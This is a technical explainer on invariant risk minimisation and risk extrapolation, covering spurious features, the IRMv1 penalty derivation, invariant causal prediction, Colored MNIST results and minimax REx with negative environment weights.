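# Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation: training models to ignore shortcuts by comparing environments

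## What is a shortcut, and why train on several environments?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx) are two methods for training machine-learning models to keep working when the data change. Both use training data divided into groups, one for each set of conditions. To ordinary training they add a penalty, which discourages the model from relying on features whose link to the answer differs between groups. IRM comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, and REx from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues.

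### Cows, camels and grass

Arjovsky and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert. The classifier reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel".

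The colour of the landscape is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but whose link to the label may change or reverse later. Many papers call this a "spurious feature". The shape of the animal is a robust feature, or "invariant feature", because its link to the label is the same in every setting under consideration. Both features predict the label, so a single set of photographs cannot show which one is the shortcut.

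The cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. It labelled cows in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a beach scene included water and seashore and no animal. This is only an anecdote, but the paper also reports measurements from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. A network trained at ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of test images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. The network probably picks up more than scenery, since lighting and camera type also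 vary by location. The network is now old, but researchers still use the data. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with photographs from the Serengeti to test wildlife recognition across continents.

### Environments and the worst case

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and minimises the average loss, a measure of how far predictions lie from the true labels. Its usual justification assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers often arrange their data to make this true. For example, the NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who built the popular MNIST set from them shuffled the examples so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys the information about which patterns hold across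 writers.

Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation keep data from different environments separate. An environment, which some papers call a "domain", is a set of data collected under one condition (a place, a period, a measuring instrument), with its own distribution over inputs and labels. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. Green predicts "cow" well in both countries, but not equally well, while the link between shape and "cow" stays the same. Pooling the data discards this difference, which is a clue that green is a shortcut.

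Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss there. The goal is a model with a low value of

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

the worst risk over a set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ that contains the training environments and many others that nobody has sampled, such as one in which every cow stands on a beach. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution: drawn from a distribution that differs from those seen in training.

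Taking the maximum over environments has drawbacks. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) considers averaging over environments instead, but that requires a probability for each possible environment, which is rarely available in a usable form. He also concedes that one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide differences between models elsewhere. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe a more practical drawback in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. In their version of the example, 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground in one environment and 70% in the other. A model that ignores the background is the best choice if the figure later falls to 0%, but it may give up accuracy wherever the figure stays above 50%. A user who knows that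 the background will go on predicting the label therefore has little reason to discard it.

### A worked example with two variables

The cow example has a weakness as a test case. As Arjovsky notes in the thesis, shape predicts the label perfectly and green only 80% or 90% of the time, so with unlimited and sufficiently varied data ordinary training would settle on shape. The harder case is one in which the shortcut really is the better predictor throughout training. Arjovsky and colleagues construct one from three lines:

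$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathrm{Gaussian}(0, \sigma^2)$$
$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathrm{Gaussian}(0, \sigma^2)$$
$$X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathrm{Gaussian}(0, 1)$$

This is a structural equation model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. Running the lines in order produces one data point. Here $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$.

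An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, which creates a new environment. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every environment made by changing the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ in any way, including extreme cases such as $X_2 \leftarrow 10^6$. The noise variance of $Y$ can also change within a finite range. The average value of $Y$ for a given $X_1$ must stay the same, because otherwise nothing learned in training would carry over. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

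A least-squares regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on $X_2$ alone gives 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other. With both variables the coefficients are

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + 1}, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1},$$

which is about (0.091, 0.909) when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and (0.048, 0.952) when $\sigma^2 = 20$. The formula has a simple reading. $X_1$ misses $Y$ by an error of variance $\sigma^2$ and $X_2$ misses it by an error of variance 1, so the best combination leans on $X_2$, and leans harder as $\sigma^2$ grows. Only the regression on $X_1$ has a non-zero coefficient that stays put. (Predicting with no variables at all is also stable across environments, but useless.)

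It is also the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk. If a rule puts any non-zero weight on $X_2$, an intervention can make its error arbitrarily large by shifting $X_2$ far enough.

### Why pooling and robust optimisation keep the shortcut

For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ with squared loss, the risk in either training environment works out as

$$R(a,b) = \sigma^2(1-a-b)^2 + \sigma^2(1-b)^2 + b^2.$$

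Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments has the same effect as setting $\sigma^2$ to 15, the average of their two values. The minimum then lies at $a = 0.0625$ and $b = 0.9375$, so ERM puts nearly all the weight on the shortcut, $X_2$. This does minimise the average risk, which is about 0.94 with the shortcut and 15 without it. More data from the same two environments would not move the weight away from $X_2$.

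In this example, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) puts more weight on the shortcut than ERM does, although its objective looks closer to the goal. DRO minimises the worst risk over all mixtures of the training environments, which, as Krueger and colleagues note, is the same as the worst risk in any single one of them. The environment with more noise always has the higher risk, except when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, where the noise in $Y$ does not affect the risk. DRO therefore fits the environment with $\sigma^2 = 20$ and returns (0.048, 0.952).

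Some versions of DRO subtract a baseline from each environment's risk, so that unavoidable noise in one of them does not decide the outcome. If the baseline is the variance of $Y$, the solution moves to the other end, (0.091, 0.909). No choice of baseline gets much further. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, a robust solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, with no negative weights. Any such average amounts to a value of $\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20, and so to a weight on $X_2$ between 0.909 and 0.952. Zero is out of reach. (REx changes this step by allowing negative weights.)

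The table gives the risks computed from the formula. The last column is for a new environment in which $\sigma^2$ is 10 but the shortcut has changed sign, so $X_2 \leftarrow -Y + \mathrm{Gaussian}(0,1)$.

| Predictor | Weights on $X_1$, $X_2$ | Risk, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Risk, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Risk, $X_2$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on pooled data | 0.063, 0.938 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 73.6 |
| DRO, no baseline | 0.048, 0.952 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 75.3 |
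| DRO, variance of $Y$ as baseline | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 70.3 |
| $X_1$ only | 1, 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The pooled predictor can perform badly even without the reversal. If $X_2$ keeps its equation and $\sigma^2$ drops to 0.1, the predictor's risk is 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the rule that uses $X_1$ alone.

### Covariate shift and the wrong invariance

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between environments that leaves the link between input and label fixed. In the two-variable example, if only the variance of $X_1$ changed, regressing $Y$ on both variables would give the same coefficients in every environment. The coefficients differ because the noise in $Y$ changes.

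Under pure covariate shift, the link between the complete input and the label is already stable, so, as Krueger and colleagues observe, there is no reason to expect a method that only looks for stable links to beat ERM. A model can still do badly if it is too small to fit every region of the inputs, or if new inputs fall where there were no training data. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that much image classification is close to this case because people label images in nearly the same way everywhere, which may explain why ERM does so well on it. On that view, the cow photographs are also an example of covariate shift, and the model fails on beach photographs because its training data were limited. The case for comparing environments is stronger when the label does not come from the input, for instance when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

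An older family of methods, from domain adaptation, instead learns input features whose distribution is the same in every environment and trains a classifier on them. In the two-variable example, this rules out $X_1$, the feature worth keeping, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The variance of any linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ also changes with $\sigma^2$ unless both weights are zero, so the only linear feature with the same distribution in both environments is a constant.

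The same thing happens when class proportions differ. Suppose 50% of the labels are positive in one environment and 90% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier must predict "positive" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect in the balanced environment can then be right at most 60% of the time in the other. (Arjovsky and colleagues give this limit as 20%, which appears to be a mistake.) Matching the features separately within each label avoids this failure, but it fails when the mix within a class changes, for example because one breed of cow is more common in one country. In all these cases, it is worth holding fixed the distribution of the label given the feature, while letting the distribution of the feature itself vary.

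### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) had already turned this idea into a statistical procedure in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It was known that the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any variables except $Y$ itself. They use this stability to search for the causes.

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests, for each subset of the input variables, the null hypothesis that one linear regression on that subset holds in every environment, with errors that are independent of the chosen variables and have the same distribution throughout. The faster of its two versions fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the leftover errors have equal means and variances across environments. ICP then keeps only the variables that appear in every subset the test did not reject.

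If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever it passes, the intersection of all passing sets contains only true causes. ICP's output therefore includes a false cause at most 5% of the time, though it may leave out real ones. With a single environment, the empty set also passes, so the intersection is empty and ICP makes no causal claim. ICP can be used without knowing which variables the interventions changed.

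One example comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C clearly varies more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, which rules out the empty subset of possible causes. Once the analysis accounts for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

ICP still fails on the two-variable example. The regression on $X_1$ has the right coefficient in both environments, but its errors have a variance of 10 in one and 20 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects it. The test also rejects the other three subsets, which leaves ICP with no accepted subsets to intersect. The theory still holds, because Peters and colleagues assume equal noise across environments and the example deliberately breaks that assumption. But noise levels differ in practice, and the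 best prediction from $X_1$ doesn't depend on them.

The number of subsets to search is a second obstacle. There are $2^d$ subsets of $d$ variables, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about $10^{236}$ subsets of pixels. Peters and colleagues suggest ways to shorten the search, such as capping the number of causes or screening the variables first. A fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any subset has the same non-zero regression in two environments is NP-hard, even when the relationships are linear and the covariances are known exactly. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This result concerns the worst case, and Gu and colleagues also give an efficient method for problems with additional structure.

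For images, Arjovsky's most important objection is that no fixed subset of pixels is the right one to find. A cow may stand in different places in two photographs, so a pixel that shows a horn in one may show grass in the other. The stable properties of cows are in features that a model has to compute from the pixels. IRM therefore learns a representation instead of searching over subsets, and requires that the same classifier on top of it be optimal in every training environment.

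## How does invariant risk minimisation work?

IRM treats a model as two parts. A representation $\Phi$ computes features from the input, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The whole model is $w \circ \Phi$, which means "apply $\Phi$, then $w$". In a neural network, $\Phi$ might be every layer except the last, and $w$ the last layer. (Arjovsky and colleagues call $w$ a classifier even when the task is regression.)

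A representation elicits an invariant predictor if one classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

One could check this by freezing the features and training a new classifier on each environment separately. If the predictor is invariant, none of these classifiers beats $w$ in the environment it was trained on.

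With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the best classifier depends only on the average label for each feature value. The definition then requires $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$ to be the same in all environments for every feature value $h$ that occurs in all of them.

Arjovsky proves a bound that shows why invariance is useful. Suppose that the loss never exceeds $C$, that the distribution of the label given the features differs by at most $\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$ between any two environments in $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, and that the expected training loss is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{ERR}}$ at every feature value. Then the risk in any environment, including an unsampled one, is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{ERR}} + C\,\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$. The second condition is the difficult one because it covers environments outside the training data. IRM can enforce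 invariance only across the training environments, and whether that invariance extends to the others depends on how many training environments there are and how they differ.

### The two-level objective

IRM looks for the most accurate model among those that satisfy the definition in training:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. The search has a constraint, which applies to each of these environments separately: no other classifier on top of $\Phi$ may have a lower risk there than $w$.

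Without the constraint, the objective is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The sum of risks is needed because a useless model can satisfy the constraint. For example, a representation that maps every input to zero satisfies it whenever the average label is the same in every environment.

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Every time training changes $\Phi$, the algorithm would have to find the best classifier in each environment again to check whether $w$ is still optimal in all of them. This is far too slow for a neural network trained in thousands of small steps, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the problem with an approximation called IRMv1.

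### From a constraint to a penalty

The derivation begins by turning the constraint into a penalty:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e).$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of this penalty. Gradient descent needs a $\mathbb{D}$ that changes smoothly with $\Phi$.

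For a linear classifier with squared loss, the best classifier in environment $e$ has an explicit formula:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right].$$

The most obvious penalty, the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$, fails on the two-variable example, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ (written $s$ from here on) is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Take the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$ with the classifier $(1, 0)$. The prediction is $X_1$ for every $c$, and $c$ controls how much of the shortcut the representation contains. At $c = 0$ the shortcut is gone, so the penalty should be zero.

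For any other $c$, the best classifier puts a weight of $s/((s+1)c)$ on the second feature, because it has to undo the multiplication by $c$. The squared distance comes to

$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

With $s = 10$, the penalty is 0.83 at $c = 10$, 1.65 at $c = 1$ and 83 at $c = 0.1$. It grows without limit as the shortcut fades, then drops to zero when the shortcut vanishes, so gradient descent moves away from the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero for large $c$. By this formula it levels off at 0.83, but its slope still leads gradient descent in the wrong direction. They also tried strong regularisation of the least-squares fit, which did not fix the problem.

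The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. The best classifier also satisfies the normal equations of least squares, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, which contain no inverse. A better penalty measures how badly $w$ violates them:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right] \right\|^2.$$

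This is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $c^2s^2$, a smooth parabola with its minimum at $c = 0$.

### Reducing the classifier to the number 1

Training could drive the new penalty to zero without making the model any more invariant. Multiplying the representation by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing the classifier by $\gamma$ leaves the predictions the same but multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^2$.

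Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$. In principle, this loses no generality, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. One permitted choice is $w = (1, 0, \ldots, 0)$, which looks odd because only the first feature then affects the prediction.

A theorem about linear models explains why a single feature is enough. Write the whole predictor as one weight vector $v$, and suppose that the risks are convex and differentiable. Then some representation and classifier make $v$ an invariant predictor if and only if

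$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when we scale the whole prediction up or down. If the condition holds, every environment's gradient is perpendicular to $v$, so we can build a representation that discards all the gradient directions and keeps $v$. No classifier on the remaining features can lower the risk in any environment.

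In the two-variable example, the rule that uses $X_1$ alone is $v = (1, 0)$, and the gradient of the risk at $v$ is $(0, -2s)$. Adding weight on $X_2$ would lower the training risk, but the direction of that change is perpendicular to $v$. Once the representation drops $X_2$, the rule is optimal in both environments.

The representation can therefore output a single number, with the classifier fixed at 1.0. For squared loss, the normal-equation penalty is then proportional to the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. A derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the general form of IRMv1:

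$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

$\Phi$ is now the entire model. The "dummy" classifier $w$ is a fixed number that training uses only to measure whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss. If the model has several outputs, $w$ multiplies all of them.

In binary classification, the model outputs a score $h$, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability $p$ that the label $y$ is 1 rather than 0. The derivative is the average of $h(p - y)$ over the environment. The penalty is zero when the scores in each environment are, overall, neither too confident nor too cautious.

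A zero derivative guarantees an optimal $w$ only if the risk is convex in $w$, as it is for linear classifiers with squared error or cross-entropy. Arjovsky notes that with nonlinear classifiers the penalty could be zero at a meaningless saddle point, and he calls designing a better penalty a completely open problem. Checking only linear classifiers is also a weaker test than the original definition, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difference can matter even on very simple problems.

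### A worked calculation with two environments

The penalty is easiest to follow in a model with one feature and one weight, $\beta$. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) gives it as $\lambda$ times the average over environments of

$$\left(-c_e\beta + q_e\beta^2\right)^2.$$

If the loss is half the squared error, $c_e$ is the mean of the feature times the label and $q_e$ is the mean of the squared feature. The bracket is zero when $\beta = 0$ and when $\beta = c_e/q_e$, which is the regression coefficient in that environment. A non-zero weight can therefore have zero penalty in every environment only if all the environments have the same coefficient.

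The same calculation works for the predictor $f = aX_1 + bX_2$ in the two-variable example. Scaling $f$ by $w$ gives the risk $\mathbb{E}[(Y - wf)^2]$, whose derivative at $w = 1$ is $2(\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY])$. From the structural equations,

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = s\,a^2 + 2s\,ab + (2s+1)\,b^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[fY] = s\,a + 2s\,b.$$

The penalty in an environment with noise variance $s$ is therefore zero exactly when

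$$s\left(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\right) + b^2 = 0.$$

With two environments, the condition must hold for $s = 10$ and for $s = 20$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves ten times the bracket, so the bracket must be zero, and therefore $b^2 = 0$. The bracket then reduces to $a^2 - a$, so $a$ is 0 or 1. Only two predictors have zero penalty: $(0, 0)$, which always predicts zero, and $(1, 0)$, which uses $X_1$ alone. Their summed training risks are 60 and 30, so minimising the risk term in the objective selects $(1, 0)$.

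With a single environment, the solutions to the condition form an ellipse in the plane of $a$ and $b$. For each ratio of $a$ to $b$, the ellipse contains one point besides the origin, where that mix of the two variables has its best scale. The ellipse for $s = 10$ passes through $(1, 0)$, through $(0, 0.952)$, which is the regression on the shortcut alone, and through $(0.091, 0.909)$, which is the ordinary least-squares solution. The least-squares solution has zero penalty, so IRMv1 does not move away from it. The second environment adds a second ellipse, which meets the first only at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$.

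The pooled ERM predictor, $(0.0625, 0.9375)$, is close to both ellipses but lies on neither. Its best scale is 0.985 in the environment with $s = 10$ and 1.008 in the one with $s = 20$, and IRMv1 has to detect the shortcut from this small difference.

In higher dimensions with squared loss, each environment defines an ellipsoid, and the invariant predictors lie where all the ellipsoids intersect. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this intersection can have several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. The objective is therefore not convex, and the result can depend on where training starts.

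### What the penalty weight trades off

At $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ERM. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the solutions of IRMv1 approach those of the original constrained problem for linear classifiers. The table gives approximate minimisers for the two-variable example, calculated from the formulas above. The last column uses the environment in which $s = 10$ and the shortcut has changed sign.

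| $\lambda$ | Weights on $X_1$, $X_2$ | Average training risk | Risk, $X_2$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06, 0.94 | 0.94 | 73.6 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.92 | 0.95 | 70.6 |
| 100 | 0.74, 0.46 | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.98, 0.12 | 11.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00, 0.03 | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| No limit | 1, 0 | 15 | 10 |

Each step down the table trades accuracy in the training environments for safety in the reversed one. The weight on the shortcut falls slowly because a small weight on $X_2$ adds very little to the penalty. Near $(1, 0)$, the two ellipses run almost parallel, and the penalty grows only with the fourth power of $b$. Dividing the weight by ten takes roughly a thousandfold increase in $\lambda$. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues publish for a similar problem multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

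A similar trade-off appears in text classification. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted actors' names into film reviews, pairing "Morgan Freeman" with positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" with negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, which keeps the experiment close to the linear theory.

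Adding a misleading name to clean reviews reduced the ERM model's accuracy by 18.6 percentage points, compared with 14.6 points for IRMv1 with $\lambda = 10$ and 4.9 points with $\lambda = 100$. The last figure may understate the effect of the names because it averages changes for positive and negative reviews that partly cancel. Overall accuracy on the shifted test data was 73.9% for ERM, 74.5% for IRMv1 with $\lambda = 10$ and 70.4% with $\lambda = 100$. The heavier penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names but less accurate overall, even on reviews without an inserted name.

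In nine other experiments with artificial shortcuts, Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRMv1 scored 2.2 to 11.7 points below ERM on data that resembled the training set. They also note that IRM reduces to ERM when the two environments are statistically identical.

### Estimating the penalty during training

Neural networks train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, so the gradient inside the penalty is an estimate. Squaring this estimate gives too large a result on average, because the expected square is the square of the true gradient plus the variance of the estimate. A model could then lower its measured penalty by making its gradients less noisy, without becoming more invariant.

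Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by computing the gradient on two independent mini-batches from the same environment and multiplying the results. Because the errors are independent, the expected product equals the square of the true gradient. Their sample code splits one batch in two, computing one gradient from the examples in even positions and the other from those in odd positions. The product can be negative on a particular batch, even though the squared gradient it estimates cannot.

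The timing of the penalty matters too. The notes to *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the code, report that the original program trains with no penalty for a few iterations and then jumps to a high weight for the rest of the run. The two-variable example suggests one reason. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the objective has local minima close to $(0, 0)$, where the model predicts almost nothing, and training that starts near zero with the full penalty can get stuck there. A path of low penalty leads from the ERM solution towards $(1, 0)$.

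### Eight linear test problems

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the two-variable example, in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have ten dimensions. Three yes-or-no choices produce eight set-ups:

- The model receives either the original variables or a scrambled version, in which an orthogonal matrix has mixed the causes and effects of $Y$ together.
- A hidden ten-dimensional variable either influences $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ or is absent.
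- The noise that changes between environments is either the noise in $Y$ or the noise in $X_2$.

The researchers used three training environments, with noise levels of 0.2, 2 and 5, and drew 1,000 samples in each experiment. They chose $\lambda$ by validating on the third environment. They then undid any scrambling and compared the learned weights with the true ones. A perfect result would match the true weights on the causes of $Y$ and put zero weight on its effects.

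In the reported results, IRM gave the most accurate weights for both the causes and the effects of $Y$ in all eight set-ups, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. ICP, the older method that searches over subsets of variables, rejected most variables as causes, so its errors were small on the effects of $Y$ but large on the causes.

The comparison with ICP is uneven, though, because only one of the eight set-ups meets ICP's assumptions of unscrambled variables, no hidden influence and constant noise in $Y$. The results are therefore stronger evidence that IRM can work when those assumptions fail than that it outperforms ICP when they hold.

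### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the test that made the method well known. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from the MNIST handwritten digits to see whether IRMv1 could find a robust feature inside an image with a nonlinear model. They create each example in four steps:

1. Give the image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. This is label noise, which no feature of the image explains.
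3. Copy the final label to a colour variable and flip the copy with probability $p^e$, which is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the colour variable is 1 and green if it is 0.

The digit's shape is the robust feature, because it gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour, the shortcut, gives the right label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The design depends on the 25% label noise, which makes colour the better predictor in training, as in the two-variable example.

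Suppose a model uses only colour, and outputs the score $+h$ for red and $-h$ for green. The best value of $h$ is the logarithm of the odds that colour predicts the label correctly, which is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the first environment and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in the second. No single value is best in both, so the penalty is above zero unless $h = 0$. A model that uses only shape has the same best value, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, in both environments, so its penalty can be zero.

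Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. The "oracle" in the table is an ERM model trained on greyscale images, so it cannot use colour.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images (oracle) | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

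A model that predicted from colour alone would be 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate at test. ERM scores close to this, and does far worse than random guessing once the colours reverse. IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher at test. That is still six points below the greyscale model, so colour probably still influences IRM's predictions somewhat.

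For an invariant model, a given score should correspond to the same probability of label 1 in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted this probability against the score and found that IRM came much closer to invariance than ERM, except at extreme scores. They suspect that there were too few examples with extreme scores to estimate the differences well. The plots also showed relationships that no linear classifier can express, which suggests that the linear penalty is incomplete.

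Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) obtained a similar but less stable result when they rebuilt the dataset in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. They measured a test accuracy of 10.5% for ERM, 62.8% for IRM and 71.4% for the greyscale model. IRM's standard deviation over ten runs was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 in the original paper.

Ahuja and colleagues proposed a way to solve the two-level problem without a gradient penalty. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of them all. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment. It should stop at a Nash equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone cannot lower the risk in its environment. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages at such equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers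 are also allowed. This holds because a large enough change to one classifier can move the average anywhere, so if no such change lowers the risk in an environment, the average is already optimal there. The argument covers many nonlinear classifiers, which IRMv1 does not.

On Colored MNIST, a version of the game without a learned representation reached 59.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, but a version that learned one reached just 49.1%. Training also tends to oscillate, because updates for one environment strengthen the model's reliance on colour and updates for the other weaken it. On a similar dataset of clothing images, training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75%. Ahuja and colleagues stop training when this accuracy is at a low point, where the model depends least on colour, and choose the accuracy threshold for stopping by looking at the training curve.

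## How does risk extrapolation work, and when does it differ from IRM?

IRM tests whether a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) uses less information, because it compares only the risks, one number per environment. Krueger and colleagues designed it to lower the training risks and make them more similar.

Lowering the average risk and equalising risk across environments conflict when one environment is easier than the rest. Lowering the easiest environment's risk improves the average but widens the gap, so REx may raise that risk instead, even though this makes the model worse on some of its training data. The gap matters because it suggests that the model depends on something that differs between the environments. If that difference grows later, the higher risk will probably grow with it.

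Krueger and colleagues describe this geometrically, treating each distribution as a point in a space and the model's risk as the height above that point. The training risks define a "risk plane". If the plane is tilted, the risk climbs as the data move away from the training environments in the uphill direction. REx makes the plane flatter, even if that also makes it higher.

Other researchers had already proposed equal risk across groups of people as a definition of fairness. In that work, equality is the goal, whereas REx uses it to help models cope with new data.

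### MM-REx and negative weights

The first form of the method, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), extends distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) beyond ordinary mixtures of the training environments. With $m$ environments, the MM-REx objective is

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f) = \max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \geq \lambda_{\min}}} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} \lambda_e R^e(f).$$

The weights $\lambda_e$ must sum to 1, and each must be at least $\lambda_{\min}$. Setting $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ gives ordinary mixtures, and therefore DRO. Setting it to $1/m$ forces the weights to be equal, which gives ERM averaged over environments. Negative values of $\lambda_{\min}$ produce the new behaviour.

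To see what a negative weight means, take two environments with distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$. Risk is an average over examples, so a half-and-half mixture of the two distributions has a risk halfway between theirs. The same arithmetic works for weights of 2 and −1, because

$$2P_1 - P_2 = P_1 + (P_1 - P_2).$$

This starts at $P_1$ and repeats the step from $P_2$ to $P_1$. A negative weight therefore extends a change between the training environments past the last one.

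The result may not be a real distribution. If a certain kind of image makes up 10% of the first environment and 30% of the second, the formula gives it a share of −10%. MM-REx can still compute the objective because it uses only the training risks, but no dataset could contain a negative share of images. Subtracting risks can also make a convex problem non-convex.

The maximum has a simple solution. It puts the smallest permitted weight on every environment except the worst, which receives the remainder:

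$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f).$$

As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, this objective grows without limit unless the model has exactly the same risk in every environment.

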